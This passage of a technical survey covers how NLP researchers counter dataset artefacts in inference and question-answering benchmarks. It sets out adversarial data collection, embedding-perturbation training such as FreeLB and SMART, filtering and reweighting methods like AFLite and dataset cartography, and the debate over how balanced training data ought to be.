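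On tests for known artefacts, the data made much less difference. RoBERTa's accuracy on the hard part of SNLI went from 84.5% to 84.7%. On the stress tests based on matched MNLI, it hardly changed for negation (61.9% to 62.2%) or word overlap (67.9% to 67.4%), but it rose for antonyms (81.6% to 85.9%) and numerical reasoning (62.1% to 80.6%). The workers' choices may explain the gain in numerical reasoning, as 38% of the first-round examples analysed involved numbers or quantities. Adversarial collection repairs the weaknesses that workers exploit, which may not be the artefacts that researchers are concerned about.

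The new data also has artefacts. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored about 33% or less on each round, no better than guessing. Adding Adversarial NLI to its training data raised its scores to 46.3% on the second round and 42.8% on the third, about two points below the RoBERTa model that also read the premise. Nie and colleagues see this small gap as a sign that the test sets are difficult. It also means that the wording of the hypotheses still partly predicts the label.

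In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) applied the method to reading comprehension. A worker reads a passage, writes a question and highlights the answer in the text. The model then answers the question, and the worker wins if the F1 score between the two answers, which measures word overlap from 0 to 100, is 40 or below. The researchers collected 10,000 training questions against each of three models: BERT, RoBERTa and the older BiDAF. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 after training on each set, or on 10,000 questions from SQuAD, the standard dataset for this task.

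| Training questions | SQuAD | Questions that fooled RoBERTa | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| From SQuAD | 82.8 | 22.1 | 62.8 |
| Fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 39.9 | 66.9 |
| Fooled BERT | 75.1 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 41.0 | 61.6 |

Training on the questions that fooled BiDAF raised RoBERTa's score by four points on Natural Questions, a dataset of ordinary questions collected without a model. It also helped almost as much with RoBERTa's own weaknesses as training on the questions that fooled RoBERTa. Adversarial data can therefore stay useful after the model that helped produce it is out of date. However, the stronger the model used to collect the training questions, the worse RoBERTa did on SQuAD. Adding the full SQuAD training set removed this loss. RoBERTa then scored 86.5 on SQuAD and 45.9 on the questions that had fooled it, compared with 86.3 and 26.7 when trained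 on SQuAD alone.

### A randomised comparison

Bartolo and colleagues' training sets differed in more than the model in the loop, because other people had written the SQuAD questions years earlier. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, dealt with this by assigning workers to groups at random. The 741 workers wrote questions about the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a pre-trained model similar in size to BERT), and a third wrote questions without seeing any model. Everyone received $0.75 for five questions. In the first two groups, each question that fooled the model earned another $0.15, so a worker could double their pay. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions.

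The researchers then made three training sets that matched in how many questions they had about each passage. For example, if three of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, those three went into the first set. Three chosen at random from the same five, whether or not they had fooled BERT, went into the second set, and three from the group without a model went into the third. Each set had about 11,300 questions. The researchers built three sets of about 14,700 questions in the same way for ELECTRA. The second set in each trio helps separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding.

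They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set. They tested the models on Bartolo and colleagues' three adversarial sets and on twelve datasets, with subjects from biomedicine to film plots, from MRQA, a 2019 competition on generalisation in question answering. The table shows the results for RoBERTa with the BERT trio, averaged over each collection of test sets. The scores are exact match, the percentage of questions for which the model's answer is identical to the expected one. The "original" questions are the 23,100 from Natural Questions that the researchers had used to train the models in the loop.

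| Training questions | Three adversarial sets | Twelve MRQA sets |
|---|---|---|
| Written without a model | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Written to fool BERT, successful or not | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Original only | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Original + written without a model | 28.7 | 47.7 |
| Original + written to fool BERT, successful or not | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Original + fooled BERT | 36.9 | 42.2 |

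Training RoBERTa on questions that fooled BERT, rather than on ordinary questions, raised its score by six to ten points on each adversarial set but lowered it on eleven of the twelve MRQA sets. The exception was DROP, whose makers had also used a model in the loop. Adding the questions that fooled BERT to the original data made RoBERTa four points worse on the MRQA sets than training on the original data alone.

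The results for BERT were worse. Its average over the MRQA sets was 33.2% after training on ordinary questions and 23.4% after training on questions that had fooled it. It gained less than two points on two of the adversarial sets and lost five on the third. ELECTRA did no better on the adversarial sets after training on questions written to fool it than after training on ordinary ones.

Much of the harm seems to come from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. When RoBERTa was trained on the random selection from the BERT group, it improved just as much on the adversarial sets and lost only 1.3 points on the MRQA sets, or 2.6 if DROP is left out. The mix of question types may explain this. Of the 1,130 questions in each development set, 148 begin with "when" in the ordinary set, 103 in the random selection and only 50 in the set that fooled BERT. Questions that begin with "who"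 follow the same order. BERT was probably good at finding dates and people, so workers had a reason to avoid asking about them. A model trained only on the questions that fooled BERT then gets little practice with some of the most common kinds of question.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

Kaushik and colleagues ran one round and did not update their models. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that the benefits would take longer to appear. To make many rounds practical, they limited NLI to ten premises, each a paragraph from an old book. Three groups of workers each wrote 550 hypotheses per round, which were either entailed by the premise or not. One group saw no model, a second saw a static one, and a third saw one that the researchers retrained after each round. After 20 rounds and a check of the labels, each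 group had about 7,000 usable hypotheses. The final models all started from a RoBERTa model already trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER.

For the test set, eight NLI researchers, three of them from the project, wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs without interacting with a model. Over the first four rounds, the ordinary data gave the highest accuracy on this set. After that, adding more of it helped little, while more adversarial data continued to raise accuracy. By the end, the model trained on dynamic data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, and the model trained on static data fell in between. All three differences were statistically significant. The best model reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people.

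Adversarial examples cost about twice as much to collect as ordinary ones, but Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value because extra ordinary examples would have added little. The advantage was smaller for ALBERT, which the workers had not been trying to fool. It scored 83.1% with the ordinary training data, 84.6% with the static data and 85.8% with the dynamic data.

The dynamic data had fewer artefacts than the ordinary data. A hypothesis-only model scored 75.4% on the ordinary data and 69.7% on the dynamic data, but these scores overstate the difference, because always answering "not entailed" would score about 58% and 55% respectively. The model's advantage over that constant answer fell only from about 17 points to 15. The link between word overlap and entailment weakened more. In the ordinary data, 54.2% of the hypotheses that shared over 90% of their words with the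 premise were entailed, compared with 41.5% of all hypotheses. In the dynamic data the figures were 47.3% and 45.4%, so high overlap was almost useless for predicting the label.

This did not make the models less reliant on overlap elsewhere. On HANS and the mismatched part of MNLI, the models trained on the three datasets were about as accurate as one another and as the RoBERTa model they started from. Perhaps 7,000 examples based on ten paragraphs were too few to undo what that model had learned from more than 900,000 SNLI and MNLI pairs.

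The two studies can both be right. Kaushik and colleagues' single round resembles the early part of Wallace and colleagues' longer study, when ordinary data also gave better results. The amount of data cannot fully explain the difference, since Kaushik and colleagues had 11,300 questions and four of Wallace and colleagues' rounds produced at most 2,200 hypotheses. The number of examples per passage may matter more. Kaushik and colleagues had about three questions for each passage, whereas Wallace and colleagues ended with about 700 hypotheses for each paragraph. People who write that much about one paragraph tend to repeat each other if they have no model to fool. They have a reason to write something new if the model already handles the obvious hypotheses and improves after every round.

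The studies also trained their models differently. Wallace and colleagues kept unsuccessful attempts and started from a model with plenty of ordinary training. Their setup is closest to the "original + written to fool BERT, successful or not" row in the table above, where RoBERTa lost little. Their expert-written test also used the same ten paragraphs as the training data, whereas the MRQA sets mostly use text from other sources. Neither study found a general benefit from adversarial examples on unfamiliar data that nobody had written to fool a model. The method therefore looks more promising for covering a fixed body of text thoroughly than for removing a model's reliance on artefacts in general.

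### Automatic attacks on words and embeddings

A program can also search for examples that fool a model. In a word-level attack, it replaces words with near-synonyms until the model's prediction changes, and the altered sentence goes into the training data with its original label. That label may now be wrong. If the premise mentions a dog, changing "dog" to "puppy" in an entailed hypothesis makes it neutral. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) notes that it is unclear how to rule out such changes without human checks, because a word's meaning depends on its context.

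Their method leaves the words alone and changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. It looks for the small change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $X$ stands for the embeddings of the input, $y$ for its label, $f_\theta$ for the model and $L$ for the loss, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change $\delta$. The method starts with a random $\delta$ and repeatedly moves it a step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, shrinking it whenever it exceeds the limit. The same calculations give an adjustment to the model's parameters at each step, and FreeLB averages these adjustments into a single update. On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, the overall score rose from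 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, instead keep the ordinary loss and add a penalty for predictions that change under small perturbations:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\tilde{x}_i - x_i\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i),\, f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

The function $\ell$ measures how far the prediction for the perturbed embeddings $\tilde{x}_i$ differs from that for the original embeddings $x_i$. The penalty doesn't use the label. SMART also discourages large changes in the model's predictions from one update to the next. With both techniques, RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the Adversarial NLI test sets rose from 53.7% to 57.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from the third round, where accuracy rose from 44.4% to 50.3%, while accuracy on the first round fell slightly.

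FreeLB is slow because it repeats the calculation for each example. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry to a competition on separating formal logic from content. FreeLB, used alongside debiasing losses, gave exactly the same score as a penalty for inconsistent predictions but took more computation, so the team dropped it when they moved to a larger model.

### Stability and artefacts

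A model can be stable under small perturbations and still rely only on an artefact. Suppose it answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "nobody". A small change to the embeddings leaves "nobody" recognisable, so the prediction stays the same and SMART's penalty is zero. FreeLB's perturbed copies keep both the word and the original label, so "nobody" predicts contradiction as reliably in the copies as in the original examples. A human adversary could break the link by writing an entailed hypothesis that contains "nobody", but that changes the sentence far more than these methods allow.

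Training for stability may even increase reliance on artefacts. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analyse a linear model with weights $\theta$ and show that its loss under attack is

$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

where $\sigma_\theta$ is the typical size of its errors on unperturbed data, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, and $\|\theta\|_q$ measures the size of the weights in a way that depends on how the attack is limited. The model can reduce the last term by spreading its weight over more features, including spurious ones.

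Suppose that a feature $x_1$ determines the answer and an artefact $x_2$ almost always has the same value. A model that outputs $x_1$ and one that outputs $(x_1+x_2)/2$ then do about equally well on the training data. If an attacker can move the input by a Euclidean distance of $\epsilon$, the first model's output can shift by $\epsilon$ but the second's by only about $0.71\epsilon$, so training against the attack favours the model that uses the artefact. This advantage disappears if the attacker can move each feature by $\epsilon$, because both outputs can then shift by $\epsilon$. It returns if the artefact varies on a larger scale than the real feature, because the model then needs only a small weight on the artefact.

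Moayeri and colleagues also examined twenty image classifiers trained against such attacks, and found that they relied more on the background of a picture than classifiers with standard training did. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) found exceptions. When the limit applies to each feature separately, perturbations can reduce reliance on a spurious feature if its correlation with the label is only moderate, or even if the correlation is very strong, provided the real feature is easy enough to learn. These results come from linear theory and synthetic data, and neither paper tested language models. Word overlap in MNLI would be a hard case by both criteria, because the overlap rule holds for 89% of the pairs it applies to and the syntax needed to correct it is difficult to learn.

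## Selecting and reweighting training examples

Many datasets already contain examples that would correct a model, but too few of them. In MNLI, for example, some pairs break the word-overlap rule, but about eight times as many follow it. Researchers can change this balance by removing some examples that follow the artefact or by giving more weight to those that contradict it. Because no new examples are written, this needs no annotators and the sentences stay natural.

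Zhou and Bansal used a list of five words to find the minority examples in MNLI that they repeated. Most of the methods below use a model instead. An artefact makes an example easy, so an example that a simple model reliably gets right may well contain one. An example that the model keeps getting wrong may contradict one. This is only a rough guide, since an example can also be easy because the inference is simple, or hard because its label is wrong.

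### Removing predictable examples

Adversarial filtering was first used to build tests. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) used it to make 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. One question begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano", and the right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". The right endings come from video captions, and a language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each question. Machine-written endings have a distinctive style, so a classifier might pick out the right ending without understanding the scene.

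To prevent this, the algorithm gives each question a few wrong endings and trains classifiers on 80% of the questions. The classifiers use only stylistic features, such as length and common words. In the other 20%, it replaces wrong endings that the classifiers easily reject with ones they score as more plausible. It then splits the questions again and repeats the process. The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance, and crowdworkers checked the endings that remained.

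This procedure needs a large surplus of candidate answers, which SNLI and MNLI do not have. It also retrains its classifiers in every round, which would be very slow with a model like BERT. *WinoGrande* (2019), which introduced a dataset of commonsense questions, proposed a lighter version called AFLite that simply deletes examples. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on a random 10% of the data, set that 10% aside, and used the model to turn each remaining example into a fixed list of numbers. AFLite then repeats three steps:

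1. Split the examples at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on one part and use it to predict the labels of the other part.
2. Give each example $i$ a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were correct:

$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for } i}{\text{all predictions for } i}$$

3. Delete the examples with the highest scores, as long as the scores are above a threshold.

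The process stops when few examples exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size. Repeating it leaves examples that are harder for RoBERTa. When Le Bras and colleagues deleted the same number of examples in one round with one model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining examples, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

AFLite should work best when the artefact is linearly predictable and the task is not, as in one synthetic test. The two classes formed concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, but 75% of the points also had extra features that gave away the class. After AFLite removed many of those points, a linear classifier failed on the remaining data, while a non-linear one could still learn the circles. Artefact and task may not separate so neatly in language data, because RoBERTa's representation may make some genuine inferences linearly predictable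 too.

On SNLI, AFLite kept 182,000 of 550,000 examples. The table shows RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| AFLite's 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Training on a third of the data therefore gave better results than training on all of it. However, Le Bras and colleagues do not give accuracy on the entailment half, so part of the gain may come from the model answering "not entailed" more often. On the stress tests and on NLI Diagnostics, a test set organised by linguistic phenomenon, filtering raised or lowered accuracy by less than three points. It helped more on Adversarial NLI. After further training on each round's data, the model first trained on the filtered set scored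 65.1% on the first round, compared with 58.5% for the model first trained on all of SNLI. The gains on the other two rounds were 0.8 and 2.7 points.

### Following examples through training

AFLite judges an example by whether classifiers can predict it from other examples. Dataset cartography instead tracks how a model's prediction for the example changes during ordinary training. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, trained RoBERTa-large for $E$ passes through the data and recorded $p_{i,e}$, the probability it gave the correct label of example $i$ after pass $e$. An example's confidence is the mean of these probabilities, and its variability is their standard deviation:

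$$\text{confidence}_i = \frac{p_{i,1} + \dots + p_{i,E}}{E} \qquad\qquad \text{variability}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_{i,e} - \text{confidence}_i\right)^2}$$

Plotting one measure against the other gives a map with three regions, which these invented examples illustrate.

| Probability of the correct label after passes 1 to 4 | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
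| 0.90, 0.96, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.90, 0.30, 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.30 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.04, 0.08, 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Hard to learn |

Most examples in the datasets that Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped, including SNLI and MNLI, are easy to learn. They trained new RoBERTa-large models on the third of each dataset with the highest variability, on the third with the lowest confidence, and on a random third, then tested the models on outside data. The third row concerns QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question. Its outside test uses passages with misleading sentences added. The outside test for WinoGrande is an older set of similar puzzles written by experts.

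| Training dataset | Outside test | All data | Random third | Hard third | Ambiguous third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 61.8% | 60.4% | 62.0% | 63.5% |
| MNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 65.0% | 64.6% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| QNLI | Adversarial SQuAD | 81.7% | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.9% |
| WinoGrande | Winograd Schema Challenge | 86.0% | 85.6% | 87.2% | 87.6% |

Training on the ambiguous third gave the best results every time, and in-distribution accuracy fell by a point at most. But the gains over training on all the data are only about two points, and the SNLI and MNLI figures are the best of three runs, not the average. The method also saves no computing time at first, because drawing the map requires training a model on the full dataset.

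NLI Diagnostics doesn't target SNLI's artefacts, but there is more direct evidence that ambiguous examples contain fewer of them. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) counted the words in SNLI that occur with one label more often than chance would explain. The ambiguous examples had far fewer such words than a random sample of the same size.

Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, use a coarser measure. An example is forgettable if the model gets it right at some point in training and wrong later, or never gets it right. They found these examples with a weak model that averages each sentence's word embeddings, ignoring word order. After five passes through MNLI, 63,390 of the 392,703 training pairs were forgettable. Minority examples were common among them. In MNLI as a whole, 31.5%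 of contradictions contain a negation word such as "not" or "never", compared with 10.4% of other pairs. Among the forgettable pairs, the figures were 9.9% and 11.5%, so the link between negation and contradiction had disappeared.

They then trained BERT for three passes on the whole dataset and three more on the forgettable examples alone.

| Trained on | Test set | BERT | BERT with extra passes |
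|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI | 84.4% | 83.1% |
| MNLI | HANS | 62.9% | 70.5% |
| QQP | QQP | 90.9% | 89.0% |
| QQP | PAWS | 34.5% | 48.8% |
| FEVER | FEVER | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| FEVER | Symmetric FEVER, version 1 | 57.7% | 61.0% |

Extra training on the same number of random MNLI pairs raised the HANS score only to 63.6%, so most of the gain came from the choice of examples. The PAWS score rose but is still below what a model would get by never answering "paraphrase".

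The HANS gain may not reflect much new knowledge of syntax either. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that ordinary BERT could already classify many HANS pairs correctly if the threshold for predicting entailment was set very high. The extra training moved the best threshold to the usual 50%, so it seems to have at least partly corrected the model's overconfidence in entailment.

The method did not improve results on the stress tests, Adversarial NLI or the hard part of MNLI. However, finding the forgettable examples with a model given only the hypothesis raised accuracy on the hard part from 76.5% to 78.0%. The choice of weak model therefore determines which artefact the method works against. The method does not require a list of words or rules, but it helps to know roughly where the artefact lies.

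### Weighting by the hypothesis

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, keep every example and target one kind of artefact, the information about the label in the hypothesis. They weight each example by

$$w = \frac{1}{P(y \mid h)}$$

where $P(y \mid h)$ is the probability of its label $y$ given its hypothesis $h$ alone. Suppose that 100 hypotheses contain "never" and are otherwise uninformative, and that 80 of them are contradictions.

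| Label | Examples | $P(y \mid h)$ | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 80 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 100 |
| Entailment | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| Neutral | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |

Each label now has a third of the total weight, so "never" no longer predicts any of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how the artefacts arose, training with these weights is equivalent to training on a dataset in which artefacts are balanced across the labels.

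In practice one has to estimate $P(y \mid h)$. They split the data into ten parts and predicted the labels in each part with a BERT model trained only on the hypotheses in the other nine. Small errors matter a great deal when the probability is low. If the true value is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.001, the weight is 1,000 instead of 100. They therefore use

$$w = \frac{1}{(1-\epsilon)\,P(y \mid h) + \epsilon}$$

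which cannot exceed $1/\epsilon$. In the example above, setting $\epsilon$ to 0.1 gives weights of 1.22 and 5.26, and contradiction has 48% of the total weight. That is well below the original 80%, but the artefact has not gone.

They applied the weights to DIIN, an NLI model from before BERT, and tested it on SICK and JOCI, where people labelled existing sentence pairs instead of writing hypotheses to fit a label.

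| Trained on | $\epsilon$ | Same dataset | SICK | JOCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | No weights | 87.0% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| SNLI | 0.01 | 78.9% | 52.7% | 46.2% |
| SNLI | 0.1 | 83.6% | 53.5% | 47.8% |
| MNLI | No weights | 76.2% | 56.7% | 41.2% |
| MNLI | 0.02 | 66.7% | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| MNLI | 0.1 | 71.5% | 58.4% | 48.8% |

The largest gain, more than seven points, came from training on MNLI and testing on JOCI. This was also the only combination in which a hypothesis-only model did worse than chance, so the artefacts there were misleading. The other gains were about two points or less, and accuracy on the original datasets fell by three to ten points.

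Reweighting also cannot help when the dataset has no counterexamples to an artefact. Poliak and colleagues found "nobody" only in contradictions, so there is no example with another label to upweight, and only new data would help with that word. The hypothesis-only BERT model here is an example of a bias-only model, which other methods use to change the loss directly.

### The costs of favouring hard examples

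Many hard-to-learn examples have wrong labels. One such WinoGrande sentence contrasts Amy's meticulous handwriting with Cynthia's sloppy handwriting and asks who was careless. The dataset wrongly gives Amy as the answer. To test how general this is, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training examples, and the model's confidence in those examples dropped. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise flipped labels from confidence alone and ran it on the original datasets. It flagged 31 of WinoGrande's 40,000 examples and about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. In SNLI, 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others.

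A method that gives hard examples more weight therefore also gives mistakes more weight. This may be one reason the ambiguous third of SNLI was better training data than the hard third. It may also help explain why BERT scored 49.6% on MNLI when Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained it only on the 17,748 MNLI pairs that BERT itself had forgotten, compared with 74.7% when they used a random set of the same size.

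Easy examples are also useful. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, it did no better than chance, although it could learn from a random 17%. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones made training work. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues avoid the problem by training on the full dataset first.

Filtering can remove good data along with the artefacts. In a stricter run, AFLite cut SNLI to 92,000 training examples. Individual annotators agreed with the accepted label on 77.8% of the remaining test examples, down from 88.1% before filtering, so AFLite had removed many examples with clear labels. Gardner and colleagues also object to deleting a whole example because of one feature. If nearly all uses of "nobody" are in contradictions, a filter could remove the word from the training data almost entirely, and the model would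 never learn what it means.

Losing data does more damage in image recognition. Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, down to 40% of its size. A model trained on the filtered data scored 10.4% on a set of difficult photographs, compared with 8.5% for one trained on a random 40% and 20.6% for one trained on the full dataset. They suggest that language models need less labelled data because they have already learned so much in pre-training.

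Filtering may also make a dataset unfairly hard for the model used to filter it. Le Bras and colleagues ran the stricter version of AFLite with three models, then trained and tested three models on each filtered dataset. The ESIM model used for filtering had different word embeddings from the one they tested.

| Model used for filtering | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa's lead over BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
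| None | 88.7% | 91.3% | 92.6% | 1.3 |
| ESIM | 61.5% | 74.7% | 78.9% | 4.2 |
| BERT | 54.2% | 61.8% | 71.4% | 9.6 |
| RoBERTa | 51.9% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 5.6 |

The ranking of RoBERTa, BERT and ESIM never changed, but the size of the gaps between them depended on which model was used to filter the data. RoBERTa's lead over BERT was largest on the data filtered with BERT and four points smaller on the data filtered with RoBERTa. BERT's lead over ESIM was largest, at 13.2 points, on the data filtered with ESIM. This dependence on the filter is mainly a problem for anyone who uses filtered data as a benchmark, and matters less for training, where the aim is to do well on other test sets.

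### Coresets: different results for images and text

Research on coresets, which are small subsets meant to train a model nearly as well as the full data, has returned to the same question. Many selection methods keep the hardest examples to avoid redundancy. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested whether this also reduces reliance on spurious features. They used eight image datasets and two text datasets, MNLI and CivilComments. One common measure of difficulty, EL2N, is the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer:

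$$\text{EL2N}(x) = \left\| p(x) - y \right\|_2$$

where $y$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The table shows worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of each dataset. For the last column, the researchers used group labels to draw as nearly equal numbers from each group as the data allowed. Waterbirds shows birds on land or water backgrounds, and 95% of the training images have the background that matches the type of bird.

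| Dataset | Random | Hardest | Easiest | Balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (images) | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
| MetaShift (images) | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% | 78.5% |
| CivilComments (text) | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% | 72.0% |
| MNLI (text) | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 57.6% |

Choosing the hardest examples beat random choice on six of the eight image datasets and tied on one, but it was more than 14 points worse on both text datasets. Even balancing the groups did not help on text, so a failure to find minority examples cannot fully explain the poor text results.

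Part of the problem seems to be the difficulty of the selected examples. On two image datasets, Dharmasiri and colleagues compared subsets with the same balance of groups, containing either the hardest examples from each group or random ones. The hardest examples gave equal or lower worst-group accuracy. When the subsets were very small, leaving out the hardest 3% of examples sometimes helped, which fits with EL2N's tendency to give mislabelled examples high scores. Both checks used images, but the same may apply to text, since labels for toxic comments are at least as open to dispute as labels for birds.

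Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, offer a different explanation for why difficulty scores mislead. Such scores depend mostly on the spurious feature, so they reveal little about how difficult the rest of the example is. Let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the spurious and the relevant feature, and $\alpha$ the share of examples that follow the spurious correlation. In a simplified model of a neural network with two classes, they prove that if

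$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

then early in training every majority example has an expected loss below that of a coin toss ($\log 2$) and every minority example has one above it, however clear the relevant feature is. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, this happens when the spurious feature is more than 1.25 times as strong as the relevant one.

To solve this, they give each example two scores, which are its average losses over the training of two networks. The first network is trained to exaggerate the spurious correlation, and the second to learn what the first has missed. Cumulative loss takes little compute and approximates how far a network has to memorise an example. The algorithm first selects examples that the first network finds difficult, then fills the remaining places according to the second score. On Waterbirds, ordinary training on the selected 10% reached a worst-group accuracy of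 91.9%, compared with 88.1% for the hardest 10% by EL2N and 81.2% for all the data with balanced classes. The improvement over EL2N was much larger on the other three datasets, but all four consist of images.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) looks for memorised examples after training has finished. Blurring the Waterbirds images changed the model's prediction for 70% of minority examples but only about 6% of majority ones. Using this sensitivity to rebalance the data raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, in a single run on one dataset. Blurring has no obvious equivalent for text, since even a small change of wording can change the correct label.

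In principle, distance in a model's internal representation can identify minority examples in both kinds of data. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat examples that lie closer to the centre of another class than to their own as minority examples. They use these examples to adjust the model's features, not to select data, and report that worst-group accuracy rose by 20 points on average across image and text tasks. Their proof requires a strong spurious feature, which some datasets may not have. In CivilComments, Dharmasiri and colleagues found that distance from the class centre in a pre-trained model was no better than chance at identifying minority examples, and only slightly better after fine-tuning.

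### Should any single word predict the label?

All of these methods move a dataset towards balance, which raises the question of how balanced it ought to be. Gardner and colleagues give the strictest answer. They define a competency problem as a task in which no simple feature, such as a single word, carries any information about the label:

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{\text{number of labels}} \quad \text{for every feature } x_i$$

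They argue that language understanding is such a task. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and would not judge a review by that word alone. On this view, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even if it reflects real usage.

They also model how such correlations arise. Suppose a writer choosing between two labels thinks of examples without bias, but discards a proportion $r$ of those that pair a certain word with the "wrong" label and thinks again. The word then appears with the other label in a proportion $1/(2-r)$ of the examples that contain it, which is two thirds if the writer discards half. Collecting more data in the same way does not change this proportion and only makes the bias easier to detect.

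The statistic $z^*$, which Wu and colleagues later used in their filter, comes from this analysis. Gardner and colleagues applied it to all 28,000 words in SNLI, with a strict correction for testing so many. A word that occurs 100 times counts as an artefact if about 57% of its occurrences are with one label, but for a word that occurs 10,000 times about 36% is enough. The test therefore flags common words such as "for" and "to", which lean only slightly towards neutral. Given a single word as input, ALBERT trained on SNLI assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with high $z^*$ than for words with low $z^*$. The words may have less influence in full sentences, because one-word inputs are unnatural.

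Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this standard is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because models can also exploit combinations of words. Suppose a training set has four reviews, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set is balanced. A model can still memorise the four pairs, and will then misread "not very good". One could also balance pairs of words, then triples, and so on, but once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, nothing in the data predicts the label, so a model can't learn the task from it.

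The same four reviews show another limit of the criterion. "Not" has no correlation with the label, yet replacing it with "very" reverses the label every time. Counting co-occurrences shows whether a word predicts the label, but not whether it matters to the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky refer to Eisenstein (2022) for a discussion of the different types of feature.

Schwartz and Stanovsky consider fully balanced data too strong a standard because it would prevent a model from learning the default assumptions that readers need. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a question about the president of the United States usually concerns the current one. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but most texts leave so much unsaid that a reader without them would understand very little. Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that filtering can keep up with better models. The first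 models tested on SWAG scored 59% at best, and BERT soon reached 86%. Scores on HellaSWAG, a successor with stronger filtering, rose from 47% to 93%.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system meant only to classify real reviews should use the word "amazing", and they intend their criterion for testing whether a model understands language. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation, but they reject complete balance as a goal for training data.

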